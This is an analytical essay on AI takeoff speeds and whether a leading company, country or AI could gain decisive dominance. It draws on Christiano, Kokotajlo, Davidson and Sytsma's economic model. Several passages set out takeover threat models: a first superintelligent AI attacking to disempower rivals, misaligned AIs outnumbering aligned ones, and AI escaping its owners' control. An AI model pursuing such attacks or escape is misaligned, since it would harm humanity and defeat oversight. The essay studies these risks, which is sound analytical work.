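Hanson's forecast relied partly on brain emulation, which looks less likely to come first now that machine learning has advanced so much faster, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes. Paul Christiano has since made an argument that doesn't rely on emulation, in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). He argues that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build an AI slightly worse than AGI before anyone builds AGI. That AI would already transform the world, and it would give its owners almost as much economic growth and military power as AGI would.

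Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, which he defines as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only compared with the days or weeks Bostrom describes, since the world economy takes more than twenty years to double at its recent growth rate of about 3% a year. If Christiano is right, when the first AGI arrives, several other actors will already have AI that is nearly as good, along with the wealth and weapons it has helped them build.

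Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this online in September 2021. They disagree mainly about what happens before anyone has superintelligence. Yudkowsky doubts that a slightly worse mind has to be almost as useful, since a chimpanzee's brain is very similar in design to a human's, yet humans are vastly more powerful. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees good at technology, so it could leave easy improvements unused for a long time, whereas AI developers want useful systems from the start and will look for such improvements all along. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson instead thinks language and culture came from several modest changes to the brain, with no clear difference in its architecture. He would like to see examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, since these would count against his view.

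Automation may be a better reason to expect a jump near the end. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that automating one step of a process makes little difference while people still do many of the others, because the process can't run at full speed until every step is automated. If AI does 90% of a project's research almost instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the project goes ten times as fast. At 99% it goes a hundred times as fast, and at 100% people no longer limit it. Two developers with almost equally good AI could therefore progress at very different rates. The effect would probably be less extreme in practice, because people would move to the tasks that AI couldn't do, and experiments would still take time.

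As in his exchange with Kokotajlo, Christiano's doubts are about companies more than major states.

### What a lead is worth before people use it

A lead in AI research doesn't strengthen a country's economy or army until people there use the AI. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this will take decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from adoption, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. Electricity required similar changes in factories. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor helped little at first, and the large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around many smaller motors.

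Slow adoption gives followers time to catch up. Suppose a country gets a new AI system one year before its rival and needs ten years to adopt it throughout the economy. If the rival adopts an equivalent system in eight years, it finishes a year before the leader.

*Against racing to AGI* cites a 2023 study of earlier general-purpose technologies by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who similarly suggest that states are unlikely to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and progress in robotics may be too slow for AI to mass-produce them soon.

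These arguments work best for power that depends on factories, hospitals or armies. A developer that uses AI to speed up its own research only has to reorganise its own laboratory, and a cyberattack doesn't require the victim to adopt anything. AI that could do a whole job might also spread faster than electricity did, because an employer could use it much as it would use a remote worker. So slow adoption could delay economic dominance for decades without stopping a leader in research from getting further ahead.

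### When being one level behind is enough

*Against racing to AGI* finds it plausible that an actor would need a large lead in AI capability to dominate its rivals. If today's best systems are at level 1, dominance might require, for example, a level-30 system against a level-15 one. But when a level-30 system arrives, the nearest rival may already have reached level 29. According to the paper, people who want to race seem to imagine instead that some level will let its owner dominate anyone even one level below.

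The levels are only labels, so whether the leader becomes dominant depends heavily on how long it takes to get from one level to the next. If the rival is always six months behind and dominance requires a lead of 15 levels, the leader has to gain 15 levels within six months.

| Time the leader takes per level | Leader's advantage over the rival |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 level |
| 2 months | 3 levels |
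| 12 days | 15 levels |

If each level takes twelve days, the leader can dominate, even though no single step is decisive and the rival is still only six months behind. Smooth progress therefore isn't enough to keep power divided. Each step also has to take a long time compared with the rival's lag, even as AI takes over more of the research.

For power to stay spread, the rival must also remain close behind the leader. *Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons why it might. Additional computing power and data may bring smaller and smaller gains, so that advancing the best AI costs more than catching up with it. Followers can also train their models on the output of the leader's model, or steal the model itself. On a five-level scale of security, where only the top level can keep out the best-resourced state attackers, AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3. But a stolen model is useful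 only to someone with the skill and hardware to run and improve it, and AI might help the leader improve its security. The leader could also find much more efficient algorithms, which might not have the same diminishing returns.

The paper adds that an intelligence explosion would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI. That is a poor argument for a distributed outcome, because the AI could dominate everyone.

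Finally, a small gap has to leave the rival able to defend itself. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this in *The Polarity Problem*. In their model, the first powerful AI attacks as soon as it can, and it wins permanently unless the second has a defence ready. The first AI therefore wins if

*attack time < lag + defence time*

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. If the lag averages 60 days, the attack takes about 6 and the defence about 3, the first AI is almost certain to win. If the lag averages 15 days, the attack takes about 30 and the defence about 3, its chance is only about 0.3%. (The days are for illustration, since the model works with any unit of time.)

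Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think the lag will probably be longer than the attack time, and defence will probably take longer than attack. Either would be enough for the first AI to win. One of their reasons comes from computer security, where an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. The advantage may shift to defenders who have the resources to find nearly all their weaknesses. The model assumes that the first AI has some attack that would permanently disempower anyone without a defence, so it can't be used to judge whether such an attack is possible.

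### Whether many AIs would be safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would prefer a world with many superintelligent AIs. In their example, each new AI has a ten percent chance of being aligned with human values. If one AI defeats all the others, the winner has a ten percent chance of being aligned. If many AIs survive, about ten percent of them will be aligned, and those will advocate for humanity.

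Having more AIs makes the aligned share very likely to be close to ten percent, without making the AIs any better on average. This is good only if ten percent is enough. The calculation below compares one AI with a hundred, assuming each one's alignment is independent of the others'.

| Share of AIs that must be aligned for humans to be safe | Chance with one AI | Chance with 100 AIs |
|---|---|---|
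| At least 5% | 10% | 98% |
| At least 10% | 10% | 55% |
| At least 20% | 10% | 0.2% |

Having a hundred AIs is much safer than having one if humans can survive with a twentieth of the AIs on their side, but much more dangerous if humans need a fifth.

Independence is also a strong assumption, because copies of one model would presumably share its faults. Suppose five developers each train a model with a ten percent chance of alignment, and each runs a million copies. The copies add no further chances of alignment, so if the five models' outcomes are independent, there is a 59% probability that none is aligned. If the developers all use the same flawed training method, their models may all fail together, and that probability could be as high as 90%, the same as with a single AI. This is a problem for anyone who expects copying to keep rivals close to the leader and power divided, because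 copying also spreads the leader's mistakes.

An aligned minority would need some influence as well. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity's position with that of small states, which often gain influence by joining coalitions. But small states do best when the large ones are divided and want their support. Misaligned AIs might be divided, since they could have very different goals, or they might all prefer not to share the world with humans. If attack is easier than defence, the aligned AIs would also have the harder job, because they would have to stop every attempt by a hostile AI to release a pathogen.

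Hanson gives another reason that humans could survive among many AIs. He expects the AIs to depend on property rights to keep the peace with each other, so killing or robbing humans would threaten institutions that protect all the AIs. One reason for doubt is that European settlers in North America enforced contracts and property rights among themselves while they took land from the people who already lived there.

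Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humans could die as bystanders in long wars between AIs. If such wars were likely enough, they say, it might be safer to take a one-time risk on a single AI. Their preference for many AIs is tentative and depends on their judgement that lasting conflict won't be too common.

### Power spread among a few

Even if no single actor wins, most people and most countries may end up with very little power. In a distributed outcome, two governments or three companies could hold each other in check and still impose their wishes on everyone else. The balance of power in nineteenth-century Europe, for example, did not protect Africans. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, fourteen states agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African state took part.

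The leaders in a race can be close together while the rest are far behind. Hanson notes that with more competitors, the best is usually closer to the second best but further ahead of the average. Similarly, the runners-up in Christiano's argument are the companies and states that can afford to build AI slightly worse than the best. His argument doesn't show that a country that can't afford this would be protected.

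Hanson also allowed for an exception to his forecast. If one group made the last breakthrough in brain emulation when computers were already cheap enough to undercut human wages, it could gain enormous wealth and use it however it liked. He suggested that developers who feared such inequality could exchange shares in advance, so that each would profit if another succeeded first, though this wouldn't help people who didn't already own part of a developer.

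## The view that a leader can win by outgrowing its rivals

A leader might gain control through economic growth, without a war or a sudden leap in AI. If its AI made its economy grow faster than its rivals', and it used the extra output to grow faster still, the rivals might eventually be too small to resist it. Some people who expect AI to improve gradually find this plausible for a large country.

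Christiano is one of them. He granted to Kokotajlo that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and added that this would tend to take less and less time as economic and technological progress sped up. He doubts that a company could do the same because, like Hanson, he thinks that keeping its technology secret would leave it with less money for computing power. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would already need a large share of the world's spending, and at that point Christiano would call it a coalition of states. Kokotajlo replied that a government could let companies sell AI throughout a booming economy, tax the proceeds, and spend the revenue on a secret project.

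A large country also starts much closer than a company does to matching the rest of the world. World output is very roughly $100 trillion a year, so a company with $1 billion a year to spend would have to double in size about 17 times relative to everyone else. The United States produces about a quarter of world output and would only have to triple.

### How a larger economy could pull away

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, sets out this argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, so countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all human work. A country could then quickly build more workers, which no country can do today. More output would pay for more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so the growth rate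 would rise. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

In his simplest case, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. The table applies this to two invented countries that don't trade or share technology. The leader starts with 60% of their combined output and a growth rate of 3% a year.

| Year | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share of output |
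|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 2% | 60% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 300% | 5.9% | 98% |

The follower stays about 17 years behind the leader, but the same delay matters more and more, as in Bostrom's example of a fast takeoff. The formula gives the leader infinite output a few months after year 33, so it can't hold forever. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything. He finds it plausible that the most advanced technology would let output double in weeks.

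Trade makes it much harder for a single country to outgrow its rivals. If the United States has 25% of world output and the other countries trade with each other, they form an economy three times as large, and they outgrow the United States. So a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that much. For the United States alone, Davidson's precedent is the Industrial Revolution, when Britain's share of world output rose eightfold. If the American economy grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world, its share would go from 25% to about 70%.

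The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) recounts that most economies had grown at similarly slow rates for centuries before the industrialising countries pulled away. Economic historians call the resulting gap the Great Divergence. These countries pulled away as a group, and Britain, which started from a small share of the world's output, never produced much more than about a tenth of it. Britain's rise is therefore a precedent for fast relative growth but not for outgrowing everyone else.

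### What it would take to keep others from following

No country can make everything it needs. The United States, for example, depends on a Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it could still outgrow the others. It might also threaten to end trade to get terms that kept it ahead, or withdraw from trade gradually. If economies were doubling every few weeks, the leader might accept a few weeks of slower growth in return for lasting dominance. The example assumes that the leader loses no more than anyone else, but a country that made the best AI and imported the machines for its chips might lose much more.

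Davidson takes diffusion more seriously. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. In his example, American AI tells German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots build more robots there. The United States would have the best AI, but much of the new machinery would be in other countries.

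To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks this is most likely to happen if the United States and its allies extend their existing limits on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try it.

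A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* also appeared, thought that secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems do all the research, because no human researchers would know anything worth leaking and nobody could plant a human spy among them. The commenter concluded that even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and the others didn't attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo. This is a good argument about research secrets, but it doesn't apply much to robots, which a foreign customer can buy and take apart.

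Members of a bloc would also face the problem of Bostrom's hundred conspirators, since a majority of them could outgrow the rest after the bloc had won. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country wouldn't have the problem because its government could stop regions from breaking away.

A leader that outgrew everyone might not stay ahead forever, because it would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and the others could then catch up. Davidson suggests that it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of the solar system's energy would still have that share after the others had matched its technology. It is less clear that a country with 60% of output could take much more than 60% of the energy, especially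 if the others could see what it was doing.

Davidson considers it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI and more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival caught up would have to double its machines every month. He first estimated that doubling them would take about a year after AGI, but later judged faster growth more plausible because the company might have far better AI by then. The company's government would also have strong reasons to intervene.

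### A model of a leader and a follower

Davidson's argument depends on whether growth feeds on itself faster than technology spreads. Sytsma (2026) models this contest mathematically in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback widens until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time. The definition therefore depends on whether the lead is growing, not on its current size.

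The model has two economies in which AI can do any job that a person can. It tracks the gap between them in *technology* (how good their AI is), *deployment* (how much of the economy's work it does) and *hardware* (the chips, data centres and energy it runs on). In simplified form, the equations are:

*change in technology gap = (technology feedback × technology gap) + (learning × deployment gap)*

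*change in deployment gap = (adoption × technology gap) + (deployment feedback × deployment gap) − hardware shortage*

*change in hardware gap = (reinvestment × income gap) + (hardware feedback × hardware gap)*

The leader also gets a temporary boost in all three, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades.

*Technology feedback* is negative if the follower's copying closes the gap. Sytsma measures the gap in logarithms. At −0.14, it halves about every five years, so a leader whose AI was four times as good as the follower's would have AI twice as good after five years. The feedback is positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. At +0.14, the leader's AI would go from four times as good to 16 times in five years and 256 times in ten. *Learning* is the improvement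 that comes from the data and experience generated by using AI.

In the deployment equation, *adoption* is how much the use of AI rises as AI improves. *Deployment feedback* is always negative, because followers adopt AI too and the leader eventually runs out of new uses. The hardware shortage applies only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap. The leader then lacks the hardware to run all the AI it wants to, and learns only from the AI it runs.

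In the hardware equation, *reinvestment* is how much faster a richer country adds hardware, and *hardware feedback* is negative because the follower builds data centres too. If investors respond quickly, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the deployment that the hardware allows, but it takes longer to open if they respond slowly.

### When the gap closes and when it widens

If hardware is plentiful, only technology and deployment determine whether the lead lasts. The gaps close if both of these conditions hold:

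*technology feedback + deployment feedback < 0*

*technology feedback × deployment feedback > learning × adoption*

Even a large lead fades if the matrix of these four numbers has a negative trace and a positive determinant; otherwise, even a small lead eventually becomes enormous. The trace condition means that the two gaps, taken together, tend to close by themselves. The determinant condition means that this tendency is stronger than the loop in which better AI leads to more use, which leads to better AI.

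Neither condition depends on the size of the head start. When hardware is plentiful, the equations are also the same for both countries, so a follower that got ahead would pull away in the same way.

When hardware is short, a different loop takes over. The leader's extra income pays for hardware, the hardware runs more AI, the AI improves with use, and better AI brings in more income. The determinant condition becomes:

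*technology feedback × (hardware feedback + reinvestment) > learning × reinvestment*

The sum of technology feedback, hardware feedback and reinvestment must also be negative.

Sytsma illustrates the model with four sets of numbers. In the "scaling wall" set, technology and deployment feedback are both −0.25, so their product is 0.0625. The product of learning (0.05) and adoption (0.1) is only 0.005, so the gap closes. The table compares the two sides of the determinant condition for each set.

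| Sytsma's name for the set | With plentiful hardware | When hardware is short |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.0625 against 0.005: closes | 0.06 against 0.0005: closes |
| Development flywheel | 0.04 against 0.81: widens | 0.02 against 0.09: widens |
| Stable gap | 0.0225 against 0.08: widens | 0.015 against 0.01: closes |
| Intelligence explosion | −0.01 against 0.01: widens | 0.005 against 0.015: widens |

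The "development flywheel" is the most surprising of these, because technology spreads quickly in it. That spread alone would halve the technology gap in about three and a half years. But learning and adoption are both 0.9, so the leader improves its AI through use faster than the follower can copy it.

In the "stable gap", the shortage of hardware protects the follower. The leader would pull away if it could run as much AI as it wanted, but it can't build data centres fast enough. The gap then takes about 32 years to halve, so it looks nearly constant over Sytsma's 20-year period. If learning and reinvestment were each a fifth higher, the gap would widen instead, but it would take nearly 190 years to double. Whether a lead is growing or shrinking may therefore matter much less than how fast it changes.

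A hardware shortage instead protects the leader if the leader can build much faster than its rival. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned at the time to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Much of the American companies' money comes from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping, so this spending isn't yet clear evidence of the reinvestment loop, which requires AI itself to earn enough to pay for the next round of hardware.

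### Why so many simulated leads became enormous

Nobody knows the true values of the model's parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. About a fifth of the runs had values that make leads fade. In 39 to 62% of all runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years.

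| Length of head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more common because the leader starts closer to it. The share of leads that fade hardly changes with the length of the head start, and is between 20 and 24% in every group.

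A hundredfold gap is extreme. Two countries that started out equal would reach it in 20 years if one grew about 26 percentage points a year faster than the other. For comparison, *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, an essay on the EA Forum, puts Britain's income per person at about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and about 25 times today.

Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion. This follows largely from the ranges that Sytsma chose. He drew technology feedback from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so about 62% of the runs had positive feedback, and therefore an explosion, built in. Within his ranges, positive feedback always breaks the determinant condition, whether or not hardware is short, so the lead was certain to grow in those runs.

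The other 1,500 or so runs had no explosion. In more than half of them the system was one in which leads fade, and only 82 reached a hundredfold gap. The model can't show whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but with the rest of Sytsma's ranges unchanged, someone sure that one was impossible would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 5%, while someone sure of one would put it at nearly 80%.

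The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automated research could make AI software improve about four times as fast. He assumes that half of this improvement matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, which gives 0.53, and he rounds it down. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.2, and about 40% of runs would have an explosion instead of 62%. The model also assumes that the difference in speed keeps growing with the gap, which is a much stronger assumption than the constant difference the estimate describes.

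Sytsma doesn't present these shares as forecasts. In the runs where the lead grew but didn't reach a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years.

### Whether a follower could respond in time

A follower might still be able to keep the gap from becoming decisive. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that a hundredfold gap took a median of about 10 years to develop with an intelligence explosion, although some runs took only three, and about 14.5 years without one.

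He took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and tested policies the follower could have adopted when the leader was five times as rich. *Full-stack denial* limits the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of data centres. In the model, it weakens learning and reinvestment, worsens the hardware shortage and lowers technology feedback. *Ecosystem containment* keeps the leader's AI out of other markets, for example with technical standards and rules on government purchases, and mainly weakens adoption. The table shows the share of cases in which each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20.

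| Policy | Without an intelligence explosion | With an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 30% | 3% |
| Medium denial | 68% | 6% |
| Strong denial | 93% | 12% |
| Strong containment | 19% | 1% |

Denial works well without an explosion because it weakens several parts of the loop at once. With an explosion, the leader's AI keeps improving itself even if the leader can use less of it. The result also depends on how strong Sytsma made the policy. Strong denial lowers technology feedback by 0.06, while the explosions range up to 0.50, so most of them continue at nearly the same speed. A policy that stopped the leader's research altogether would work better, if a follower could carry it out.

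Denial can prevent 93% of these outcomes. If the follower could really restrict the leader's hardware, the leader didn't yet have a decisive economic advantage in those cases, because by definition no policy open to the follower can overcome such an advantage and restore the balance. But a country with a fifth of its rival's income can restrict the rival's hardware only if it controls something the rival needs.

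Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results better support the claim that acting early matters than the claim that it matters more than force. In explosion cases, strong denial averted a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time when the follower acted early, and 12% of the time when it acted at a fivefold gap. But at a fivefold gap, strong denial averted four times as many of these cases as weak denial did. Without an explosion, strong denial worked almost equally well across the earlier starting points, while delay reduced the effect of weaker denial more.

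Waiting may be more dangerous in practice than in the model. Because the model's parameters stay constant, a policy strong enough to shrink a twofold lead would also shrink a fiftyfold lead. In the model, a late start fails mainly because the lead reaches a hundredfold before the policy has had time to work. But a real country with a fiftieth of its rival's income would probably have lost most of its means of pressuring that rival.

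Acting early carries a risk that these tests don't measure, because they include only leads that became enormous. A real follower wouldn't know whether the lead it faced would become enormous or fade by itself. If it guessed wrong, it could start a damaging conflict for nothing. Sytsma recommends watching how quickly AI use is growing, how much income goes into new hardware, and how much AI improves through use. A follower might learn earlier from these than from the size of the lead whether the lead is about to grow.

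### From a larger economy to control

The model has only two sides, so a third country can't join the follower, sell hardware to both or overtake them. Adding coalitions could change the result completely. The model also leaves out the possibility that someone goes to war to stop the leader or that AI escapes its owners' control.

The leader also never starts out behind in technology, deployment or hardware, though in reality different countries could lead in each. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* argues that the countries with the best AI models won't necessarily gain the most from them economically. Brookings describes Chinese policymakers and companies as more focused on efficient models and AI adoption than on the race to AGI. If learning from use is as important as it is in the development flywheel, a country with slightly worse AI that used much more of it could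 pull ahead. A country that matched the leader's best model, as China's DeepSeek seemed to do in 2025, could still fall behind if it couldn't afford to run that model widely.

Assuming constant parameters makes extreme results more likely. Copying may become more attractive as the gap grows, since there is more to copy. Sytsma notes that if this made catching up easier, the gap would stop at some very large size instead of growing without limit. He also found that a decisive economic advantage could still be possible if AI couldn't replace people completely, although feedback through deployment would be weaker while human work still mattered.

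Even a hundredfold gap in income might not give the leader control. Sytsma measures income per person, so if the follower had four times as many people, the leader's economy would be only 25 times as large. He leaves open whether economic dominance would become military or political dominance. The American economy is very roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. A country that had outgrown all its rivals would face the same obstacle, though it would have far more money and research to help overcome it.

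## Whether faster invention lengthens or shortens a lead

In Sytsma's model, a single number, technology feedback, determines whether a leader invents faster than its follower can copy. In 2019, Kokotajlo considered whether the leader would still outpace the follower's copying if AI made everyone invent much faster. He concluded that it might well pull away, but later withdrew the argument after finding a mistake in it.

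### Why a short lead seemed to be enough

Kokotajlo started from Christiano's slogan that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world, although such a future might seem to favour a distributed outcome.

He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guesses that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of three years should be enough if progress becomes 10 times faster, and about four months if it becomes 100 times faster. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

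It is doubtful that the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the Europe of 1910. Germany imported most of its oil in 1939, and its tanks and aircraft might have run out of fuel first. But the argument requires only that some lead is long enough to dominate, and that the lead needed gets shorter as progress speeds up.

Kokotajlo also had to explain how one project could get ahead of a world that does far more research. In his model, each project can use all public ideas plus those it has discovered and kept secret. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones, and ten rivals have 80 each. The rivals have 800 secrets between them, but each can use only 1,080 ideas, while the leader can use 1,100. Having more ideas helps the leader find new ones faster, so it pulls further ahead of each rival without inventing more than all of them together. The rivals could pool their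 secrets, though Kokotajlo expected this to be harder to arrange than a trade bloc.

The leader also has to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to become only a bit more common, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same as today. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He also thought investors or a parent company could fund a project for about five years without it selling its discoveries, as DeepMind's parent company was doing at a cost of about a billion dollars a year. That example is now dated. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI expects the leading companies soon to have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, so a project that sold nothing would need a backer willing to spend far more.

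In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies stop publishing early on. The leader starts a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales cut the lead to six months. He equates this with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, though his own conversion gives 5 to 50 years. Six months would match his 30-year lead only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

### The mistake

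A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo realised that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he compares the leader and a follower to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Similarly, if every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader gets further ahead in ideas while its lead in time stays the same.

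In reality, projects also use public discoveries. Kokotajlo imagines a leader that makes 10% of its discoveries itself and gets 90% from public research. He compares public research to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration. The distance between the cars then grows only slightly, so the second car covers it in much less time as both speed up.

Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas. If its followers gain 100 ideas a year, they need a year to catch up with where it is now. If they gain 1,000 a year, they need about five weeks, so the same secrets give the leader a lead only a tenth as long.

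Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead while progress sped up would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still thought a single project might gain a decisive advantage, but said his main argument for this had been overturned. He also noticed that his new model fit poorly with his reading of history, in which power has become more concentrated and rapid takeovers have happened many times.

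### When the correction matters

The correction matters less if domination depends on the lead in ideas rather than in years, as one of Kokotajlo's readers suggested. Kokotajlo replied that if the lead in years needed for domination had fallen in proportion to the rise in ideas per year, that would be good evidence for this view. Nobody seems to have measured this.

If a leader needs a 30-year lead to dominate and followers gain 100 ideas a year, the leader needs to be 3,000 ideas ahead. A leader that is three years ahead has a lead of 300 ideas, a tenth of what it needs. If everyone's pace rises tenfold, 3,000 ideas become a three-year lead, but 300 ideas become a lead of about 16 weeks, which is still a tenth of what the leader needs. In Kokotajlo's first argument, the required lead shrinks from 30 years to three while the leader's own lead stays at three years. If both shrink, faster invention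 alone doesn't change how close the leader is to domination.

However, some routes to domination need a fixed amount of time. If a leader needs six months to build and launch enough missile interceptors, a three-year lead is long enough but a 16-week lead isn't. Faster invention then protects the followers, unless it speeds up factories and rocket launches as much as research. Domination might also depend on how many secrets the leader has relative to everything its rivals know. An extra 300 ideas could matter a great deal against a rival with 1,000 but very little against one with 10,000.

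### How much of its progress the leader makes itself

How fast a leader with 300 secret ideas can reach the 3,000 it needs depends on its *in-house share*, the share of its new ideas that it discovers itself and keeps secret. Kokotajlo assumes that a project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. If the leader's ideas grow by 10% a year and a tenth of that growth is in-house, its lead in ideas grows by only 1% a year, while its followers speed up by about 10% a year.

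More generally, if everyone's pace rises by a factor *s* and the in-house share is *h*, then:

*new lead in ideas = old lead in ideas × s^h*

*new lead in time = old lead in time × s^h ÷ s*

This assumes that no secret ideas leak and that followers are as good as the leader at using the ideas they have to develop new secret ones. The table applies it to the leader with 300 secret ideas and a three-year lead.

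| In-house share | Lead in ideas after a tenfold speed-up | Lead in time after a tenfold speed-up | Speed-up needed for 3,000 secret ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 380 | 4.5 months | 10 billion times |
| 30% | about 600 | 7 months | about 2,000 times |
| 50% | about 950 | 11 months | 100 times |
| 100% | 3,000 | 3 years | 10 times |

If the leader makes all its own discoveries, a tenfold speed-up is enough, as Kokotajlo first argued. No realistic speed-up is enough if the leader makes only a tenth of them.

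The 30% row seems to contradict Kokotajlo's guess that a corporation doing 30% of the relevant research would probably have enough to dominate. Whether it does depends on the corporation's nearest rival. If the rival has no secrets and the rest of the world publishes everything, the rival gains 70 ideas for every 100 the corporation gains, so the corporation is 3,000 ahead by the time it has gained 10,000. But if the rival secretly does 25% of the world's research, the corporation gains only 75 ideas for every 70 the rival gains, and its lead after gaining 10,000 is less than 700. So 30% might be enough for a leader with no serious competitor, but it probably isn't enough in a close race.

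The in-house share also depends on what other projects do with their discoveries. If they stop publishing, the leader and its followers all have to make more of their own discoveries. Everyone slows down, so the leader's lead in time lasts longer. A follower that keeps its work secret to protect itself may therefore help the leader stay ahead.

### If ideas get harder to find

New ideas often take more work to find as a field matures. Suppose AI lets researchers do ten times as much work, but each new idea takes five times as much work as before. Followers then progress only twice as fast, so they need six months to find the leader's 100 secret ideas, instead of the five weeks they would need if ideas had not become harder to find. This helps a leader that needs time, but it is worse for one that needs more ideas, because that leader has to find the hardest ones while its followers are still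 finding easier ones it already has.

Another of Kokotajlo's readers argued that each capability has its own easy discoveries, so progress in it comes in a burst and then slows. Different projects would then lead in different capabilities. Kokotajlo replied that if taking over the world requires many capabilities, the bursts might average out, leaving the ability to take over spread fairly evenly, though he wasn't sure. The bursts would matter more if one capability were decisive alone, as a reliable way of finding every nuclear submarine might be.

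### How long a secret lasts

The table applies only if nothing leaks. In practice, the leader's store also depends on how long its secrets last. A leader that discovers 100 secret ideas a year and keeps each one secret for a year has about 100 at any time. If it discovers 1,000 a year and they stay secret for just as long, it has about 1,000, but a rival that learns everything by copying is still a year behind. To reduce that lead to five weeks, the rival would have to get the secrets ten times as quickly.

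One reader of the *Review* suggested that leaks and spying depend on social processes that wouldn't speed up as much as technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but didn't know whether it would be enough to offset the automatic shortening of its lead. He predicted only that a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid progress.

Rivals can learn a company's secrets by hiring its staff. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) finds that companies which hire AI staff from firms with flat hierarchies and a habit of experimenting tend to update their products faster and get patents sooner. This may be partly because faster companies attract such people. If research went ten times as fast, researchers would be unlikely to change jobs ten times as often. Each one who left would know more new ideas, but rivals would still wait about as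 long for someone to leave.

The leader can also hire from its rivals. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It thinks copying doesn't favour followers very much, partly because staff and ideas move in both directions.

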